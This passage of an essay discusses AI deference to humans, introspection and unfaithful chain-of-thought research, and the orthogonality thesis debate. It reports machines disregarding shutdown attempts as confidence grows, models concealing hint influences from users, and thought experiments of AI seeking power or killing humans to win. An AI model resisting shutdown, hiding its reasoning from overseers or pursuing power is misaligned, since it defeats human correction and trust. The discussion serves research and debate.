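by deferring, where E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. This quantity is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might also be bad. If the robot is certain of its objective and of the action's value, the gain is zero. An action that is certainly worth +10 yields 10 whether or not the robot asks first.

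The robot's doubt is useful here because it is about the action's value to the person, and the person's decision is evidence of that value. The Nanny cannot have this kind of doubt because its measure of happiness is fixed. It expects people to veto the drip, which it values at 9, and leave it with ordinary improvements worth 6.6. Asking permission would therefore lower expected happiness by 2.4 points, even if the Nanny knew its calculations might contain errors.

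#### When the person errs or the doubt runs out

If the person sometimes makes mistakes, deferring becomes less attractive. Suppose that the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

This exceeds the 4 points from acting at once when *e* is below one third. A robot with this much doubt should therefore defer even to a rather unreliable person. As it grows more confident, the person must be more reliable for deferring to be worthwhile. The table shows the value of each option as the robot becomes surer that the action is good.

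| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 8.45 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | about 9.4 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

When the robot's probability that the action is good is above about 0.974, it does better by ignoring the person who errs 5% of the time. At 0.80, a veto from that person lowers the probability to about 17%, so the robot should stop. At 0.99, the same veto lowers it only to about 84%. The action is still worth about 5 points on average, so the robot, calculating just as correctly, concludes that the person has probably made a mistake.

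Uncertainty about what people value can make a machine defer to them, but the machine becomes less uncertain as it learns, and so has less reason to let them stop it. Yudkowsky calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*. If the machine has learned correctly, people may lose little when it stops deferring. But it may also become certain of something false, because its designers gave it a range of possible human values that left out the true ones. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that errors of this kind can lead a machine to disregard a person's attempt to shut it down. More evidence would not necessarily correct such a machine, since it can only choose among the possibilities it started with and may treat each new protest as another human error.

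## Knowing how one reached a conclusion

A reasoner that knows it makes mistakes still has to find them, and knowing how it reached each conclusion might help. Suppose a bank clerk turns down a loan and says it was because the applicant's income was too low. She has *introspective knowledge* of her reason if what she says is true and she says it because income decided the matter. If the applicant's handwriting had put her off instead, she would have said that.

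She could also give the same answer without knowing her reason. His handwriting may have put her off, and she may sincerely cite income because clerks usually refuse loans for such reasons. Psychologists call a sincere but invented account a *confabulation*. She may know that reviewers uphold nine in ten of her refusals. That makes her well *calibrated*, meaning her confidence matches how often she is right, but she may still not know what led to any one refusal. Or income may really have been her reason, but she cites it only because the bank's rules exclude anyone who earns so little. A colleague who knew the rules could have given the same answer without knowing anything about her thoughts.

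Researchers deal with this last possibility by comparing an insider, the person or model being studied, with an outsider who has the same public evidence. If the insider is more accurate, she has *privileged access*, or information about her own thinking that outsiders lack. She may have it even if she is no more accurate, since outsiders can guess correctly, but her accuracy wouldn't be evidence of it.

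### People's reasons for their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None mentioned the stockings' position, and when the interviewer asked whether it had affected them, almost all said no.

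In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of related answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them, but these reports bore little relation to the real effects. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for one word the number of people who reported an influence was more than twice the number probably affected.

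An older experiment by Norman Maier shows that people can solve a problem without knowing what led them to the solution. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it. Fewer than a third said that seeing the cord swing had helped, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which was no real help. All of these people said the twirling had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

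Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by asking themselves what would plausibly cause a choice of that kind. If so, an observer who knows only the outline of the situation should give the same answers. In a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file about an applicant for a crisis counsellor job. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each judgement. Observers who had not seen the file guessed what the effects would be. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

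| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about what had shaped their view of the applicant's intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate, at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argued that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

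They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies could not show that people are never accurate. Critics later objected to some of the statistics, and a reanalysis of the job applicant study found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. Many psychologists have since preferred to have people think aloud during a task, because people who explain their thinking afterwards forget and invent a good deal.

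### Hints that go unmentioned

A language model's chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, because the model writes it before answering and every later word can depend on it. Researchers call it *faithful* if it includes whatever determined the answer. They usually test this by asking the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

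Miles Turpin and colleagues published an early version of the test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They showed models a series of worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always (A). On new questions, the models chose (A) more often even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning to support it that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

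More recent models often mention the hint, but not where the user will see it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 freely downloadable reasoning models exam questions with misleading hints, and collected 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted answer over the correct one. He checked the model's preliminary reasoning and its final answer to the user separately. In 11.8% of cases, the model mentioned the hint in neither. The final answer left it out in more than half. Models most often acknowledged the hint in both places when it appealed to a professor's authority (58.8% of cases). When the hint was one that Young classes as unethical, they acknowledged it only in the preliminary reasoning in 62.7% of cases.

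*Lie to Me* (2026) reports an even wider gap for one model, GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. Those figures come from a keyword search and are approximate. But a model that discusses a hint in its reasoning and then leaves it out of its answer clearly has information about the hint. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) separates failures of candour from failures of self-knowledge more sharply. The experimenters inserted a reason for leaving something out directly into a model's reasoning, such as a supposed hatred of humans as grounds for not naming Einstein. Models that acted on such reasons still failed to disclose them, even though the reasons were there in plain text. An interviewer who saw only the answers might mistake this failure of candour for a failure of self-knowledge.

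Cases in which a model never mentions the hint are harder to interpret. The model may be aware of the hint's influence and not mention it, or it may be unaware of the influence, as Maier's puzzle-solvers seem to have been. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint introduces a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. The chain of thought would then be a series of reasonable sentences that favor the hinted answer, with no false step and no single moment of influence for the model to report. Some of Young's cases may also be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint, in which case the model was right not to mention it.

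Mentioning the hint doesn't prove introspection either, because another model could read the same prompt and guess that the hint had an effect. Hint tests therefore measure how complete the written reasoning is. To find out whether a model knows how it reached an answer, researchers have to examine its computation.

### How a model adds

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku led it to answer 95 when asked for 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths. One roughly estimated the total, while the other worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. If the first path narrows the total to between 88 and 97, for example, then 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

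When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools: adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. They found no sign of carrying when they traced the computation, though they relied on a simplified stand-in for the network and may have missed part of what happened. The model had learned from human writing how to explain sums, but it had learned to do them by whatever method made its predictions accurate, and nothing in its training required the explanation to match the method.

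The model's account is a confabulation by the standard applied to the clerk, since the model would presumably have given the same explanation whichever method it had used. Its arithmetic was correct, though, and its method was sensible for a system that has to produce the answer in a single pass. People are often no better at describing such mental operations. Nisbett and Wilson borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller, in which someone asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name can usually say only that it just came to them. Claude would have been more accurate if it had said that the answer, 95, just came to it.

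### Predicting one's own behaviour

Another test is to have models predict their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) define introspection as access to facts about oneself that could not be derived from training data alone. They trained a model to answer questions about what it would do in hypothetical situations, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it used information the records did not contain.

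The advantage was limited to short and simple behaviour. The models had trouble predicting anything that required reasoning over long outputs, such as a story they would write. The training also did not improve their performance on related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves. A model may predict itself well just by working out its answer to the hypothetical question and describing that answer. This would be a private source of information, but it would show only what the model would do, not why.

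Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, later looked for the same advantage in models without special training. They tested 21 open models on their knowledge of language, including grammar. A language model assigns a probability to every string of words, so the researchers could measure directly whether it gave "the keys are here" a higher probability than "the keys is here". They then asked the model in words which sentence was acceptable. If the model were consulting its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them better than they matched another model's, but they did not. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) explains that where a model's answers did seem to fit its own probabilities best, this was largely because similar models give similar answers.

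A second disagreement concerns *temperature*, the setting that determines how much chance affects a model's choice of each word. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, treated a model's estimate of its own temperature as a minimal form of introspection. Song and another group of colleagues found that the estimate depended on the style of what the model had just written. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that a different model that saw only the prompt and the sentence could judge the temperature just as well, so the first model had no advantage from judging itself.

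Other evidence comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky choices or write insecure code without describing these habits to them. Afterwards, the models could say that they were inclined to take risks, or that "the code I write is insecure". These reports are true, and the training caused them, but they may not depend on the dispositions they describe. Training on risky choices might make a model choose riskily and, separately, make it more likely to call itself "risky". *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) discusses this concern, which other researchers call *causal bypass*.

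Calibration is open to the same doubt. Comsa and Shanahan cite work from 2022 in which researchers trained models, with some success, to predict whether they knew the answer to a question before answering it. This is useful, and a model that does it well knows something about its own limits. But it may have learned only that questions about obscure people are hard, which anyone could tell from the question.

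### Planted concepts

Researchers can rule out some of these alternatives by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its report changes too. Lindsey did this in experiments first published in October 2025 and reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He asked a Claude model to talk about a word such as "bread" and recorded its *activations*, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network. He then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented bread. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added the pattern to the activations while the model answered.

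Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most effective injection layer and strength. To succeed, it had to report an injected thought and name the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't have found out by reading its own answer. Across 100 trials with no injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect anything, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. Injection also did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

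The model failed on most trials. Once, with the pattern for "ocean" in place, it said that it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, its answers suggested that it had noticed the planted concept in only 2 of 50 trials. Some successful answers included vivid descriptions of how the thought felt, which Lindsey warns the model may have made up.

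Another of Lindsey's experiments deals more directly with how a model reached its output. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's own reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. But if he also added the concept of bread to the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model said it had meant the word and defended it. So the model seems to check its earlier internal state when deciding whether an output was its own. The experiment also shows that altering that state can lead the model to claim a decision it never made.

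#### Noticing without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts and two of the largest models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%, but neither named the right concept more than about 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple".

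The models' wrong guesses tended towards common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had sensed the planted concept even dimly, those guesses should have been related to it. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones. When the researchers added the pattern only until Qwen began to reply, it noticed the intrusion about as often but mentioned the concept much less, particularly if they had planted it in the later layers. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then guess what it was. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people know they have made a choice and supply a likely reason for it.

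Testing whether a model can detect injected thoughts requires careful controls. At one setting where Qwen's introspection looked genuine, it also claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still think there was a real effect at that setting. At many other layers, it was as likely to say that a different model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) finds that injecting a concept into small models makes them more likely to answer "yes" even to unrelated questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

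Models can also make the opposite error and fail to report information they carry. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied that anyone had planted a concept, although its middle layers carried a clear signal that someone had. The signal faded in the last few layers, before it could affect the answer. After the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts the researchers had planted, up from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, but this was still only about a third of the 3.17 bits needed to identify nine equally likely concepts perfectly.

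Training may have taught models to deny that they can introspect. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) find in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that the parts of a network that support introspective detection work against those that make it refuse requests. In a summary of the paper, they add that this ability is absent from models trained only to predict text and appears when developers train them to be assistants. A model's denial that it can introspect is therefore weak evidence that it can't.

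Researchers also disagree about what this detection shows. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) sets out the objection that models may be detecting any anomaly, since they cannot reliably tell interference with their activations from odd input text. A smoke alarm similarly detects smoke without representing anything about itself. Lindsey had tried to rule out such explanations by requiring the model to register the planted state as its own, but he acknowledged that he had only indirect evidence that it did.

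*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) comes closer to direct evidence. The researchers intervened at a particular position in the text and asked the model to report where, if anywhere, this had happened. The visible text was identical in every trial, so the model could not infer the answer from it. The researchers identified internal components that affect whether the model reports an intervention and others that affect which position it names. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes training models to report low-level signals in their own networks and checking that the signals cause the reports. It leaves open whether models have privileged access without such training. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results on privileged access as mixed.

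### Which steps a model can report

Planting a word tests whether a model notices an intrusion, a task unlike anything it does in ordinary use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied the concepts that models use when they work out an answer on their own. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated a pattern of activation that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say that word immediately or later. They could then see which words the model was ready to say at each point, including words it never said.

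Some of these unspoken words were steps in the model's reasoning. Given the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the pattern for "spider" in its middle layers before it answered 8. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that depended on an unstated step. The answer changed to fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

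These reportable patterns made up only about 6 or 7% of the variation in the network's representation of a typical concept, but reports depended on them almost entirely. In one experiment, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and the researchers tried to make it name a different one by swapping part of the representation. Swapping the reportable part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped all the rest.

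Much of the model's skill did not depend on these patterns. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still spot a French sentence among the Spanish ones.

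Another test used passages with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued a passage, it ended its lines in about the right place, but no number appeared in the reportable patterns. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear there, and the model answered 46. When the researchers replaced the forties with the sixties in those patterns, the model answered 65 but still ended its lines in the same place. The model can therefore report line length accurately even though the number it reports does not control its line breaks. A person who asked why it had started a new line might mistake the number for the reason.

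The method can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers consider it an imperfect picture of what the model can report. They also take no position on whether the models have experiences. Still, the results help explain why Claude could not say how it adds 36 and 59, since its way of adding is probably one of these automatic skills. By contrast, when Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 became reportable in that order, before the answer 49. A model may therefore be able to report its intermediate steps without being able to explain how it carried out any of them.

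### Whether good reasoning needs self-knowledge

Maier's puzzle-solvers found the pendulum solution and Claude correctly answered 95, though both gave false accounts of how they did it. So a system's false account of its reasoning does not by itself show that the reasoning was bad. Treating poor self-report as disqualifying would rule out most people as reasoners. An accurate account does not show that the reasoning was good either, since a person can know exactly how they reached a mistaken conclusion.

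A defender of the argument from bizarre conclusions can reply that reasoning includes checking and correcting one's conclusions, which requires some access to how one reached them. Nisbett and Wilson's own work supports this reply. They point out that many of the effects they describe would disappear if people were aware of them, because a shopper who knew she was favouring the right-hand stockings would correct for it. A model that does not detect a hint's influence on its answer cannot correct for it, and will probably make the same mistake when given another hint.

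The work on reportable patterns also supports the reply, because it suggests that what a model can say about a situation can affect how it acts. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these patterns, the model could still write fluently and do many routine tasks, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it did not write down. They also trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the patterns the training had added largely undid the improvement.

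However, if a conclusion can be tested against the world or against a proof, how one reached it hardly matters for checking it. Anyone can check that 36 + 59 is 95 by subtracting 59 from 95, whatever method produced the answer. Nisbett and Wilson quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had an important idea about a class of functions as he was stepping onto a bus. He did not know what had prompted the idea, but he later proved it.

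Self-knowledge matters more for judgements that have no independent check, such as which applicant is more likeable or whether a test environment is real. Even then, it can come from testing as well as introspection. A shop can rearrange the stockings and see whether people's preferences change. A model could answer a question again without the hint, or pass the evidence to a fresh copy that has not seen its earlier reasoning. Anthropic did something like this with Claude Mythos 5, and the copies recognised most of the signs of a real system that the original had explained away. A system that knows it is fallible has a reason to run such tests, but it has to suspect an influence before it can test for it. Even Nisbett and Wilson were no better at predicting which influences would matter than their subjects were at reporting them.

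A machine that lacked both introspection and procedures of this kind would keep making certain errors without noticing, and a critic could fairly call that a defect in its reasoning. But the defect would not explain the dopamine drip, because the Maverick Nanny could truthfully describe every step of its reasoning and still use the same measure of happiness.

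## Whether intelligence includes judging one's goals

Many people would hesitate to call a mind intelligent if it never asked whether its final goal was good, but AI theorists often would not hesitate. They disagree partly about what "intelligent" means, but also about whether a machine clever enough to be dangerous would question its final goal, and what it would do if it did.

### Intelligence as success at any goal

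AI researchers often use "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this idea into a formula. They call anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards an *environment*. It could be a maze, a game of chess or a game of guessing how coins will land. The total reward in any environment is at most 1. An agent's intelligence is

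Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more.

Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one with a weight of 1/2 and a more complicated one with a weight of 1/4. An agent that earns 1 in the simple environment and 0 in the other scores 0.5. An agent that earns 0.4 in the simple one and 1 in the other scores 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45. The formula ranks the first agent higher, but equal weights would reverse the order. Across the full range of environments, however, an agent must do well in many of them to score high. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it could only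 play chess.

Legg and Hutter defend the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification for the definition. Different weights would change which agents score highest, but the goals would still go unexamined.

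The goal in each environment is whatever earns a reward there, and the formula does not rate that goal. A program that rewards an agent for curing malaria could be as short as one that rewards it for spreading malaria, and success in either would then add the same amount to the score. The agent also has no control over what earns a reward. Legg and Hutter write that the framework would become meaningless if it did, because a perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward all the time, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

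Some critics object that a machine might score well on Legg and Hutter's measure without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter answer that understanding matters to them only if it affects performance, in which case their formula already partly measures it. In many environments, an agent has to work out what somebody wants to earn its reward, so a machine with a very high score would probably be good at interpreting requests. It would use that skill to please or deceive people, depending on which earned more reward.

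### Mitchell and Russell's debate

Mitchell sets a higher bar for calling a machine intelligent. On the Munk Debates podcast, she and Stuart Russell, a co-inventor of the off-switch game, debated whether the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks (risks of human extinction). According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean by incomplete instructions. In her view, it would be a mistake to call a machine's intelligence superhuman if it burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task, because it would lack common sense that even humans have. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as easily as beneficial ones, and that it is very difficult to specify what "good" means in a single objective.

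The writer of this account thinks Russell and Mitchell meant different things by "intelligence". Russell meant the capacity to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to friendliness or helpfulness. Her use may be closer to everyday English. People might not call a corporation intelligent if it rigidly pursued a short-sighted goal, however effectively, but they do see a kind of intelligence in the way a dog or a horse responds to them.

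Loosemore similarly complains about definitions of intelligence that the Maverick Nanny can satisfy. He and Mitchell can reasonably say that ordinary usage supports them, but we can't determine from usage whether anyone could build the Nanny or how much damage it would do.

A commenter on the account of the debate suspects that Mitchell also made a claim that goes beyond usage. We can reasonably expect a capable machine to distinguish what people say from what they mean when they give it instructions, but Mitchell seems to assume that it would also examine its own core programming for such discrepancies and repair them. The commenter compares the machine to a person who discovers that their parents wanted them to want something else but keeps their own desires. This is close to Bensinger's argument that a machine can know what its makers meant without caring.

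### The orthogonality thesis

Russell's reply relied on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom published in 2012. The thesis is that "more or less any" level of intelligence could be combined with "more or less any" final goal. Bostrom described the two as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so a highly intelligent agent could have the final goal of counting grains of sand. He wrote "more or less" because he accepted some exceptions, such as a superintelligence whose final goal is to be stupid.

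He used "intelligence" to mean, roughly, instrumental reasoning, the capacity to find good means to a given end. The thesis is easy to believe on that definition. A programmer can make a chess engine play to lose instead of to win by reversing how it scores positions, and the engine will search just as skilfully as before.

The thesis concerns what is possible and does not imply that every goal is equally likely. Engineers do not choose goals at random, and a machine trained on human writing may be much more likely to have the goal of curing disease than of counting grains of sand. The thesis is also compatible with an agent thinking about ethics, since a machine could know a great deal of moral philosophy and use it only to predict what philosophers will do.

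### Müller and Cannon's objection

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that people who warn of human extinction from AI unknowingly use "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the usual argument as follows.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
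3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think both premises are true when read charitably. But premise 1 is about *general intelligence*, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Premise 2 is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to pursue a goal that is taken as given. If the premises are about different abilities, the conclusion does not follow. Treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't fix this, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for that part.

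Müller and Cannon then test whether either sense of intelligence could work in both premises. If intelligence means general intelligence, they doubt premise 2, because people with general intelligence sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Someone brought up to maximise paperclips could come to think this was a waste of a life. If it means instrumental intelligence, they doubt premise 1. The program AlphaZero, for example, plays Go better than any human but threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board.

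Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous. Its goal is to maximise its chess performance, and it infers that it would play better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and nobody able to switch it off. Müller and Cannon point out that it becomes a threat only by going beyond the *frame* of chess moves and considering what else is relevant. They take the term from the frame problem, and they consider the ability to move between narrower and wider frames an important part of general intelligence.

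They illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders and stay alive, but the problem he is solving hardly changes. A general has to keep redefining the problem as the battlefield changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

Their other illustration is an imaginary Go system with superhuman instrumental intelligence. The table paraphrases four thoughts that are accessible to this system on the usual story and four that are not.

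| Accessible | Not accessible |
|---|---|
| I can win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery |
| I cannot win if I am switched off | I am responsible for what I do |
| My chances improve as I dominate the world | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights |
| I should kill all humans to improve my chances | Some things are more important than my winning at Go |

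Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can realise so much about what is relevant would not also realise that its goals need examining. This limit seems arbitrary to them.

The example of the general suggests a possible reason for the line. She gives up the battle because this helps to win the war, so she is using a larger goal to decide which smaller ones to drop. She doesn't ask whether her side ought to win. Müller and Cannon also mention an adult who lets a child win at chess, which comes closer to supporting their argument, but the adult already cares about the child's enjoyment. A machine with winning as its only final goal has no other concern to weigh against it, however broadly it considers its situation.

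Their conclusion is more limited than their argument might suggest. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great, possibly catastrophic, harm if people designed or used it badly, and they say they may have missed a sound argument for existential risk.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He works through four ways, listed by Müller and Cannon, in which a superintelligent machine might keep a terrible goal:

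1. It is unable to reflect on its goals.
2. It is able to, but doesn't.
3. It reflects on its goals but never revises them.
4. It revises its goals but does not act on the new ones.

He rejects the first because a superintelligence can by definition think about anything humans can. He rejects the fourth because AI theorists define a machine's goal as what it acts to bring about, so a goal that had no effect on its actions would not be its goal. He leaves the second open. A superintelligence would constantly reflect on its instrumental goals, but how often it would examine its final goal may depend on its design. He suggests from human experience that taking a detached view of one's life is sometimes useful, but admits that extending this to machines is wild extrapolation.

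His main argument concerns the third possibility. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It has not yet changed its goal, so it still judges what is better by the number of paperclips. To use invented numbers, it might expect to make a trillion paperclips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it switches to conservation, so it keeps its goal. Its reflection may have been very subtle, but it has confirmed the goal the machine started with.

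The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not look past this narrow view and see that ecosystems are more valuable by some more fundamental measure. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier, then pursue that". This reply is consistent, but it makes the claim hard to refute, since any machine that abandons paperclips for a better goal would not count as a paperclip maximiser.

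#### Two senses of "accessible"

Häggström answers the Go example by distinguishing two senses of "accessible". A thought is *weakly accessible* to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and *strongly accessible* if the machine can also conclude that it is true. Every thought on Müller and Cannon's lists is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because humans can consider them all.

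Greater intelligence can make a thought less accessible in the strong sense. A clever agent is less likely than a foolish one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Similarly, if the Go system never concludes that killing all humans has negative utility, the claim may be false for that system. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, and killing all humans doesn't change the number of wins, then killing them has zero utility.

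This works for "utility", a technical term that theorists can define relative to an agent's goal, but it is less convincing for ordinary words. A machine that has learned English knows that "better" does not mean "producing more wins at Go", and it could agree that keeping promises is better than breaking them in the sense that English speakers intend. Häggström's second answer avoids this difficulty. He supposes that the claim about killing means that killing would lead to more violations of the Ten Commandments, or to a world with less pleasure and more suffering. The machine could see that both versions are true, and so have correct beliefs about morality, but it would reply, in effect, "Yes, but so what" and keep the same plans.

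He also doubts that flexible goals are a sign of intelligence. He argues that people try out different aims partly because they don't have a clear view of what they want, which makes them easy to influence. The maximiser, by contrast, has a precisely defined goal. His closest human comparison is a heroin addict who robs his old mother to pay for the next dose. The example illustrates single-mindedness but gives little reason to consider it a form of intelligence.

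### Moral truth and the motive to act on it

Häggström acknowledges that his reasoning would fail if three philosophical claims were all true. The first is *moral realism*, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone's goals are. The second, which he calls *moral cognitivism*, is that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover these truths. The third is *moral internalism*, here the view that any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows these truths must act on them. He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Under it, the paperclip maximiser would learn that its goal was wrong and give it up. He concedes that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable goal of making paperclips is possible.

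Each claim is contested, and if any one of them is false, the machine could keep its goal. If there are no moral truths, it has nothing to discover. If moral truths exist but intelligence does not reveal them, it may never learn them. If it can know them and remain unmoved, it may recognise that it is doing wrong and carry on. As Müller and Cannon point out, Kant thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to follow it, while Hume denied this. Bostrom says that Hume's view would support the orthogonality thesis but that the thesis does not require it. For example, a machine that believes killing is wrong might have some motive not to kill, but a far stronger desire for paperclips could still outweigh it.

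Müller and Cannon regard the idea of a machine with moral insight but no moral motivation as an extra assumption that its supporters need to defend. They ask whether such a machine is possible and whether one with no motivation at all would be dangerous. The second question is easy to answer for the paperclip maximiser, which lacks only moral motivation and is still strongly motivated to make paperclips.

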